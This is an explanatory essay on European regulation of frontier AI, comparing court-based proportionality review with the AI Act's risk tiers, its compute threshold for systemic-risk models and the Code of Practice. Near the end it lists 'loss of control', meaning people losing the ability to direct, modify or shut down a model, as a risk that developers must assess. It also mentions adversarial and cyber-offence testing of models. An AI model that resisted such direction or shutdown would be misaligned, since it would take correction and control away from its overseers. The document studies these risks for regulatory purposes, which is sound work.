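# Rights-based and risk-tiered regulation of frontier AI in Europe

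## What rights-based review and risk tiers are

European law has two ways of deciding what the developer of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model must do. In rights-based review, a court or authority looks for an interference with someone's fundamental rights, such as the rights to life, privacy or non-discrimination, and checks whether the interference is proportionate. In risk-tiered regulation, lawmakers sort products or activities into risk classes and set fixed duties for each. The main example of risk-tiered regulation is the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024.

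Rights-based review and risk tiers both apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. General-purpose models can do many different tasks and fit into many products. Both methods are least certain to work well for catastrophic and emergent risks. Catastrophic risks involve mass death or comparable and possibly irreversible damage to society. Emergent risks are those that nobody foresaw and that appear only in training or use.

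Two courts make the final rulings on fundamental rights in Europe. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, applies the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. It belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more member states.

### The proportionality test in Luxembourg

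A government may limit most fundamental rights if its reasons are good enough. Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions, and *Article 52*, a page of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reproduces them with the official explanations. A limit must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary and genuinely serve either an objective of general interest or the rights of others.

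The Court of Justice applied all of these conditions in a March 2024 case about identity cards. A 2019 EU regulation required member states to store two fingerprints in every card. A German citizen wanted a card without fingerprints, the city of Wiesbaden refused, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether the regulation was valid.

The judges first considered the legal basis. In the passages that appear in FRA's *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024), they held that the law permitting an interference must itself define how far the interference goes. Its wording may still be open enough to "keep pace with changing circumstances", which matters for any rule about fast-moving technology. The fingerprint regulation met this requirement because it was precise. The judges then considered whether the regulation took away the essence of the right, which no public aim can justify. They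 found that it did not, because fingerprints alone give no overview of anyone's private and family life.

The rest of the test compares the measure with its aim. In its ruling on fingerprints in identity cards, the Court accepted the aims of preventing forged cards and identity theft and making verification systems work together (Pingen 2024, *ECJ Ruling on Fingerprints in Identity Cards*). A measure must be suitable, meaning able to advance such an aim. According to *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies under European Law*, the Court rejects a measure at this step only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The Court had earlier accepted fingerprints in passports despite an error rate that was not negligible.

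Necessity is harder to satisfy. An interference with privacy or data protection must be strictly necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well. A milder measure that works somewhat less well does not make the one lawmakers chose unnecessary. The obvious alternative in this case was a facial image alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The mandatory insertion in identity cards of two fingerprints is compatible with…* (2024) records the Court's finding that this would be less effective.

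Even a necessary measure can fail the last step, where the judges weigh the seriousness of the interference against the importance of the aim. Fingerprints are sensitive data, and the rule could affect 370 million of the EU's 440 million citizens. The German court had pointed out that authorities detected only 38,870 fraudulent cards between 2013 and 2017, and that the number was falling. But the rule included safeguards, since only qualified and authorised staff could take the prints and special rules covered children under twelve. The Court upheld the fingerprint requirement but struck down the regulation containing it, because the EU had adopted it by the ordinary legislative procedure when the correct one required unanimity among governments in the Council. To avoid harm to citizens, the Court kept the regulation in effect until the EU replaced it, with a deadline of 31 December 2026.

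The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises EU lawmakers on privacy, has drawn practical guidance from such judgments. Its *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) lists what makes an interference serious: sensitive data, large scale, the number of people with access, precise conclusions about private lives, and a lack of awareness among those affected. The more serious the interference, the more detailed the rules and safeguards must be, and the EDPS expects lawmakers to show clearly that a measure is necessary and proportionate. The test therefore takes into account how serious an interference is, although a measure either passes or fails.

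### The looser Strasbourg form

Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, Article 52(3) of the Charter gives it the same meaning and scope, though EU law may provide more protection. The official explanations that FRA reproduces list the right to life and the right to private life among these rights, so judgments of the Strasbourg court set the minimum protection that the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg must give them.

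According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), an applicant must first show that the complaint concerns private life, family life, home or correspondence. If a public authority interfered, the interference must accord with the law, pursue one of the aims listed in Article 8 and be "necessary in a democratic society". If the complaint is instead that the state failed to protect the applicant from somebody else, it concerns a positive obligation, and the judges look for a fair balance between the individual and the community.

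In all these cases the state has a "margin of appreciation", a zone of discretion within which the judges accept its choice. The margin is narrow where an especially important part of a person's existence or identity is at stake. It is wider where European states disagree about how important an interest is or how best to protect it, and often where the state has to weigh private interests against public ones. In Hatton v UK, for example, the applicant complained that night flights at Heathrow airport caused persistent sleeping problems. According to Minority Rights Group's *Hatton and Others v. UK (application No. 36022/97)* (2003), the court found no violation because the authorities had struck a fair balance within their margin.

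A wide margin can also lead judges to set aside the search for a milder measure. The Council of Europe's handbook on AI and human rights, *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, includes the least restrictive means in the Strasbourg necessity test. Yet when the Strasbourg judges upheld a British ban on political advertising in the 2013 Animal Defenders case, the majority's central question was whether the legislature had stayed within its margin when it adopted a general measure, rather than whether less restrictive rules were possible (O Fathaigh, 2013). Most rules on AI are general measures too, so a parliament that has debated them carefully may well get similar latitude.

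### Risk as probability and severity

Regulators who work with tiers need a way to compare harms that have not yet happened. Risk, in the AI Act's definition, is the probability of a harm combined with its severity; the wording is in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

A one-in-ten chance of injuring 100 people and a one-in-a-million chance of injuring ten million both give an expected ten injuries. Many people would still fear the second more. The Act's definition of risk contains no formula, so how much extra weight a rare catastrophe deserves, if any, is a matter of judgment.

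Risk tiers assign legal duties according to such estimates. The European Commission's *Recital 26*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, states that rules should match "the intensity and scope of the risks". The Act therefore bans some practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems and imposes transparency duties on certain other systems. Most applications fall outside these categories. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's federal network regulator, gives email spam filters and personalised product suggestions as examples that face few rules or none. The Act puts the most capable general-purpose models in a separate class for "systemic risk", which means a large-scale risk specific to their capabilities. The definition covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health, safety and security, so regulators must count as risks some of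 the harms that judges protect people from in rights cases.

Risk-based laws differ in who assesses the risk. Dunn and De Gregorio's *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) compares the draft Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under the GDPR, the organisation that processes the data assesses the risk and chooses the safeguards. Under the draft Act, lawmakers did most of the assessing in advance and left firms little discretion. Dunn and De Gregorio also contrast the yes-or-no logic of traditional rights law with the sliding scale of risk analysis, but by their own account the Act uses yes-or-no logic too, since a firm with a high-risk system either meets its requirements or does not. The draft they studied had no separate regime for general-purpose models. In the final Act, lawmakers define which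 of these models pose systemic risk, and the developers of those models must evaluate the risks themselves.

### Two meanings of "proportionality"

Lawyers use the word "proportionality" in both methods, but not always to protect the same people. In the fingerprint case it protected citizens from the state, whereas in discussions of the AI Act it often means that regulators must not burden firms more than the risk justifies.

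Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, worked out this second meaning for tests of AI models. Several of them, including both lead authors, work at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They asked when a regulator may require a developer to run a particular test. The test is suitable if it yields enough information about the risk. It is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information. The steps are the same as in the fingerprint case, where the Luxembourg judges weighed the privacy of card-holders, but the burden here is the developer's money, computing time and staff, along with any intrusion into its systems.

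The two uses have a common origin. According to the official explanations, the wording of Article 52(1) comes from a 2000 judgment in which the Court of Justice discussed restrictions on rights in the regulation of a market. Firms can also invoke Charter rights, such as the right to property. Still, a call for "strict proportionality" can mean strongly protecting the public against surveillance or a developer against testing. Suppose a regulator orders a developer to store and scan every user's prompts for signs of hacking. Users may object that the order invades their privacy, and the developer that it costs too much. These objections can have different answers, because scanning may be cheap but very intrusive.

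### One imagined model under both methods

Suppose a company trains and sells access to a general-purpose model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, including programs that hospitals, banks and power companies run. Defenders can use the model to repair flaws and attackers can use it to exploit them, but nobody has been harmed yet.

A judge in a rights case needs to know whose right is at stake and who is interfering with it. On the day a model is released, there may be no answer. The company releasing it is private, and nobody yet knows which patients an attack on a hospital would endanger. But if police later use the model to break into someone's phone, a public authority is interfering with private life, and the full test applies. If the company trained the model on personal data, data protection law binds it directly because, as the EDPS notes, the Charter's conditions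 for processing such data cover private actors as well as the state. And if an attacker shuts down a hospital, a patient may argue that the state broke its positive obligation to protect life. That obligation can extend to threats from private firms. The Council of Europe handbook describes a possible duty on states to assess the risks of AI systems and act against foreseeable ones.

A regulator working with tiers can act before anyone is harmed. It first asks how likely serious misuse is and how much damage it would do, and the developer of a model in the systemic-risk class has duties before any attack. Mougan and colleagues use almost this situation as their worked example. The regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval, a test that needs few resources and shows the model the exact code segments where researchers have planted flaws. A model that fails with so much help is unlikely to succeed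 in real conditions. Success is only a weak sign of danger, so it would justify more resource-intensive tests, such as BountyBench, which is closer to the way security experts work, or CyberGym, which has a larger and more varied set of flaws.

Rights-based review has difficulty with improbable harm spread over a whole population. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a national power failure is hard to present as an interference with any particular person's rights. Risk tiers cover that chance but can miss the benefits. The legal scholar Ebers (2024) criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, relying little on empirical evidence and not classifying risks case by case. In the imagined case, the benefit of defenders repairing flaws might outweigh the harm from attacks, but the duties follow from the model's class regardless of that comparison. The probabilities may also be little better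 than guesses. If competent assessors put the yearly chance of a major attack anywhere between one in a thousand and one in ten, the expected harm varies a hundredfold.

### Where the cases differ

Courts and regulators differ in five ways when they deal with dangerous technology: what triggers action, when they act, who must prove what, how they treat unknown risks, and what they can order.

A rights case arises from an interference with a right or a failure to protect one, while tiered rules apply to a product because it belongs to a certain class. Rights-based review therefore tends to come later. The fingerprint judgment came almost five years after the regulation, whereas many duties under the AI Act apply before a product reaches the market. This difference in timing is not fixed, because some laws require an impact assessment, a written study of possible harm to people, before an activity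 begins.

A Strasbourg applicant has to show that the complaint falls within a protected right, and the state then has to justify any interference. Under the AI Act, developers have to produce evidence about their own products. It is harder to decide who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Dunn and De Gregorio use the American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's distinction between a precautionary view, that society should reject a new technology until someone shows it is safe, and an optimising view, that society should take only the precautions that are worth their cost. EU law has its own precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before science has fully established it.

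Both methods have difficulty with unknown risks. Judges can apply an old right to new facts, and the Strasbourg court interprets the Convention as a "living instrument" in the light of present conditions, but judges usually do this after a dispute has arisen. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to negative effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable". Read literally, this wording covers an unforeseeable danger only after it has had a negative effect.

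The Court of Justice can strike down a law or, as in the fingerprint case, declare it invalid but keep it in effect for a time. A Strasbourg judgment is against a state, so it affects a company only through what the state does next. The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines measures aimed at the AI system itself. Withdrawal keeps a system from becoming available on the market, and recall returns it to the provider, takes it out of service or disables its use.

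## The AI Act's tiers and its class of models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and its tier depends mainly on its intended purpose. A general-purpose model can be part of thousands of products with different purposes, so lawmakers sorted these models by capability instead. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, who uses a system professionally.

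### The tiers for AI systems

Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier. Companies may not offer a system that exploits someone's age or disability to change their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only in a few situations, such as a search for a missing person. In 2026 the EU added a ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

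Providers may sell a high-risk system if it meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, use training data of adequate quality, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it logs events and a person can oversee it. The system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but sets no numerical threshold, so the provider first judges what is acceptable, and an authority may later disagree. Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.

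Article 50 adds transparency duties. People must be able to tell when they are talking to an AI system, providers of image and text generators must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. The Commission presents the systems covered by these duties as a separate tier of "limited risk". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves that tier out because legal scholars have argued that it is not a distinct level of risk. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and also subject to the transparency duties.

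Providers of all other systems have almost no duties under the Act, although data protection, consumer and product-safety law still apply to them. A tool for finding software flaws, built on the imagined model, would probably be in this group. Article 5 does not ban such tools, and the list of high-risk uses does not include them. The list covers AI in critical infrastructure only when it serves as a safety component in running that infrastructure, so it leaves out a tool that outsiders could use to attack a power grid. The tiers for systems therefore do not cover one of the clearest ways a frontier model could lead to a catastrophe.

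### Entering and leaving the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes into the high-risk class. One is for products, and it requires two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, or be such a product itself, and that law must require an independent body to assess the product before sale. Software that detects tumours in scans will usually qualify, since it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

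The other route depends on how a system is used. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It names specific uses in each area, such as filtering job applications. A system with one of these uses is high-risk from the start, without anyone having to show that it is dangerous.

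Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares material for a later assessment. The law firm Freshfields' description of the Commission's draft guidelines gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The draft guidelines are stricter about groups of AI agents that work together, where a component can stay outside the class only if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose.

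A system cannot leave the class if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. An employer's tool that scores job applicants would therefore stay in the class, but one that converts CVs into a standard format could leave it.

The provider makes this decision alone. It must document its reasons before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to a national authority on request. The Commission can add to the four conditions or delete any of them if it has "concrete and reliable evidence", but no change may lower the overall level of protection.

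### The class for general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and lawmakers were still negotiating it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A tier based on intended purpose did not suit a model that could write essays, translate contracts and debug software. The final Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release to the market.

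Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

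Lawmakers then used two definitions to divide general-purpose models into those with systemic risk and those without. Under Article 3(64), a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is a risk that is specific to such capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model.

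The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to be classed as having systemic risk. The first is for technical tests to show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The second is for the Commission to designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Designation matters for dangerous models that took little computation to train.

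The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to designate models with systemic risk. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation. Later criteria cover the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the model's autonomy, access to tools and reach. The law presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so two competent officials could disagree about whether to designate the same model.

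A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission under Article 52 once its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the class. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the provider, which is closer to the precautionary view than to the optimising one. A provider whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

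Providers of models in this class have the duties in Article 55. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. If the imagined model that finds software flaws were in the class, its developer would have these duties even if a product built on it fell outside every tier for AI systems.

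### Working out the compute threshold

A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For the usual kind of language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the total in training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or fragments of words. The 6 approximates the number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model.

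Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens:

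6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the threshold. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above it. V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most of the benchmarks in its comparison.

Both estimates cover only the main training run. According to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), the legal total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions after release. A developer can therefore make a model more capable by letting it reason longer without bringing it closer to the threshold.

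The Act's threshold is a total number of operations, not a number per second as Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, describes it. An AI chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 800 years to reach 10^25, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month. Developers have to reserve that much hardware in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act's recitals, developers should know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. A capability test cannot give such early notice because it needs a model to test.

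The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of Article 51 as at 27 July 2026, although this is an initial figure that "should be adjusted over time", according to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period.

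In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption, while lowering it to 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3 and many weaker models.

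### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. Its main effect was to delay requirements. Those for the high-risk uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that should supervise and certify these systems.

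The delay will have effects beyond the new dates, because a provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers whose content generators were on the market before August 2026 received a shorter extension, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output.

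The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the product route. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer makes a system high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. They also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028.

They did not amend Articles 51 to 55. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. As of December 2026, the developer of a frontier model has to assess the model's systemic risks, while the maker of a hiring tool has another year before the high-risk requirements apply.

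The AI Office already had sole responsibility within the EU for general-purpose models. The amendments also give it sole responsibility for many AI systems built on those models, if the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. For example, the AI Office supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises a hiring tool that a small company builds on the same model. The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualifies as one. National authorities still supervise systems in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and most of those in law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts.

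For the systems in its remit, the AI Office receives reports of serious incidents and arranges any independent assessment that the law requires before sale. It has the investigative powers of a national market authority and can impose fines. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. It is uncertain whether the Office will have enough specialists for this work. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

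### Tiers and data protection law

Leufer, Hidvegi and Zornetta argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the AI Act departs from the GDPR's rights-based approach, and that this weakens its protection of human rights. Leufer and Hidvegi have both worked for the digital-rights group Access Now. Under the GDPR, people can generally ask a company that holds their data to show it to them, correct it or, in some cases, erase it, whether the processing is dangerous or harmless. Under the AI Act, a person's protection depends largely on whether lawmakers put the system on a list.

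The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act under Article 2(7), which lawmakers amended but kept in 2026, so a person may have rights under the GDPR that the Act does not give them. The main new exception allows companies to process sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in AI. They may do this only where it is strictly necessary and other data would not work, so the risk-tiered Act includes a condition taken from rights law. The GDPR is also partly risk-based. Gasiola and colleagues note that it too refers to the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights.

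Leufer and colleagues are most persuasive about systems outside the high-risk class, where the Act gives affected people little to rely on. Catastrophic risk is a harder case for their approach. A model used in a cyberattack on a power grid may never have processed the victims' personal data, and in that case data protection rights would not have prevented the attack.

### Putting harm to rights on a scale

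Ebers objects more fundamentally that risk is the wrong measure for rights. Drawing on the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, Ebers argues that fundamental rights are minimum guarantees, so an activity is either lawful or unlawful. Ranking violations from trivial to serious suggests that some are tolerable. Risk analysis also tends to look at averages over a population, which can hide a severe injustice to a few people. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission itself concluded that it could not quantify the Act's effect on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

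Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts routinely measure interferences with rights, because the proportionality test depends on how serious an interference is. Courts also attach sums of money to violations. In Bindl v Commission, the EU's judges awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. The award supports their argument less well than the proportionality cases do, because compensating someone for an unlawful act does not make the act acceptable.

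They propose ranking harms instead of pricing them. An official who cannot say how many euros a loss of privacy is worth may still be able to say that constant surveillance of workers is worse than a badly targeted advertisement. Such a ranking is useful, but multiplying it by probabilities can be misleading. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of causing a "high" harm and another a 20% chance of causing a "medium" one. If medium counts as 2 and high as 3, the scores are 0.3 and 0.4, and the second system looks worse. If the ranking stays the same but each step is ten times as bad as the one before, so that medium counts as 10 and high as 100, the scores are 10 and 2, and the first system looks much worse.

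Gasiola and colleagues partly avoid this problem with what they call a severity-first approach. The regulator first asks how bad a harm would be and considers its probability only if the severity passes a certain level. They find this order in the Act itself. Lawmakers chose the uses in Annex III for the severity of their possible effects, and Article 6(3) then exempts systems that are unlikely to cause them. If regulators classified systems by expected harm alone, an extremely severe but very improbable disaster could fall into the lowest class.

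They also disagree in part with Ebers's complaint that the Act lacks a risk-benefit analysis. In their reading, lawmakers first weighed the harm to rights against a system's purpose, then the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. The ban on emotion recognition at work shows the first step, because its exception for medical and safety uses makes sense only if purpose counts. Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider benefits when it adds a use to Annex III. But this weighing happens when officials write the categories, so a provider cannot ask for lighter requirements on the ground that its high-risk system is unusually beneficial.

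Much of the dispute goes away if one separates deciding whether a company has violated someone's right from deciding which systems a regulator should examine first. The first is a yes-or-no question that should not depend on a score. For the second, an authority with forty inspectors and several thousand systems to choose from needs some kind of ranking. Ebers's objection applies fully when a firm uses a low score to justify a violation, but much less when a regulator uses scores to set priorities.

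### Firms that classify themselves

Even a sound scale gives poor results if the party applying it benefits from a low score. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for when providers and deployers choose the measurement method that puts their system in a lower risk class.

A provider can make the same risk look smaller or larger by choosing which event to measure. Suppose a system causes serious harm in one in every million conversations. The provider can truthfully report a risk of 0.0001% per conversation. But with ten million conversations a year, the system will cause about ten serious harms a year, and the chance of at least one is more than 99.99%.

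Providers can also exploit missing evidence. A provider that has seen no harm in its data may put the probability at zero, which rewards it for collecting little data. A more cautious analyst would calculate an upper limit. After 1,000 trials without a harmful result, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by the usual 95% standard, or up to 30,000 harms over ten million uses. For events that have never happened, such as the use of an AI system to make a biological weapon, past frequencies provide almost no information. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations so that a firm cannot pick only the most convenient one.

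The Act has some protection against this. Systems that profile people cannot use the exit. National authorities can also reassess a system that a provider has wrongly placed outside the high-risk class, and fine the provider if it did so to avoid the rules. Under the 2026 amendments, however, providers that use the exit must still register but no longer have to enter a short summary of their reasons in the database. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but journalists and affected people have less to examine than before.

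Frontier developers have less room to choose their own classification, because a count of arithmetic operations is harder to reinterpret than a probability of harm. They can still dispute which computation to count, and they carry out the later risk assessment themselves.

### Disputes over the systemic-risk class

Ebers argues that the class for general-purpose models is not truly risk-based. A risk-based law, Ebers says, looks at particular uses and estimates how probable and severe their harms are. A general-purpose model has no particular use, and the definition of systemic risk concerns broad effects on the market or society. Ebers also considers the compute threshold a poor substitute for an estimate of risk, because a model's danger also depends on its design, the quality of its training and the context of use. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model's capability can be far out of proportion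 to the computation used to train it. Ebers attributes the figure of 10^25 largely to politics, since France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

The best defence of the threshold is that it only decides whom to examine first. It is easy to check before release, and a provider can contest the result. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold, using tests and other criteria from Annex XIII. Ebers accepts that the Commission can correct the threshold and add better indicators. This defence is weaker while the Commission leaves the figure unchanged and gives low priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

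Carey thinks the difficulty lies in the concept of systemic risk. Lawmakers did not know what harm these models would do, and in Carey's account they used the term as a stand-in for that uncertainty. The definition of high-impact capabilities is circular in practice, because it compares each model with the most advanced models of the day instead of describing any dangerous ability. The compute threshold is based on older models and does not identify the harms a provider should prevent. Carey also criticises the yes-or-no sorting, which treats a model just over the threshold the same as one far above it.

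A fisheries example that Carey takes from the legal theorists King and Thornhill shows how a rule can outlast the science behind it. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would survive. Scientists later questioned catching the largest fish, because this removed the genes for growing large from the stock.

Carey's main worry is that if the law does not specify the risks, the firms that create them will, through their own assessments and the voluntary Code of Practice that they helped to draft. Firms may concentrate on dangers that engineers can measure, such as help with hacking, and neglect slower damage to democracy or equality.

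Carey does not propose leaving these models unregulated. There is also a good reason for open wording, since lawmakers writing a closed list of dangers in 2021, before ChatGPT, would probably have missed several that now concern regulators. A definition based on comparison with the most advanced models also stays current as the technology improves, while a list has to be amended. Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, so they would have to do much of the assessment under any system.

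The Act defines the class by reference to the most advanced models, which keep improving, but the threshold is fixed at 10^25 training operations. As more developers exceed it, the class will include more models that no longer match the most advanced ones. Their providers can ask for an exception, but the Commission then has to examine each request, using staff it could otherwise assign to the few models at the frontier.

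## The Code of Practice: which risks developers must assess, and how much testing is proportionate

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks, but it does not specify the risks or the tests. Most of that detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which Carey feared would let firms define the risks themselves. Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

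A company that follows the Code can more easily show that it complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this advantage as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the law. But the drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support, while Meta said it would not sign.

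### Identifying the risks

Each signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. It must then identify the systemic risks of each model. Every signatory has to include four, which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines in these words:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents"
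- Loss of control: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- Cyber offence: "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems"
- Harmful manipulation: "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions

The entry on cyber offence also mentions the automated discovery of software flaws. The developer of the imagined flaw-finding model would therefore have to assess the risk of cyber offence even if it sold the model only to defenders.

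The Code can also cover risks to fundamental rights, but through a longer process. The signatory must list further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter gives examples to draw on, including risks to privacy, free expression and non-discrimination, and risks from sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. The signatory then checks each risk against the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the condition that it must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It also considers possible sources of the risk in the model, including discriminatory bias and a tendency to "hallucinate", or present false statements as facts.

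Suppose a provider finds that its model rates job applicants with foreign names lower than others. The bias affects a fundamental right and could spread through every hiring tool that uses the model. But if the provider's older and weaker models have the same bias, the provider can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it off its list of risks. The provider must describe to the AI Office how it arrived at the list, so officials can challenge the omission. It must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office and the Commission's scientific panel, so either can point out a neglected risk.

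### Analysing the risks and deciding what is acceptable

For each identified risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It gathers evidence from sources such as research papers, incident records and interviews, and it tests the model. The testing must be at least state of the art and include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. Open-ended testing is the chapter's main protection against emergent risks before release, since most other tests look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. After release, the signatory must keep monitoring the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

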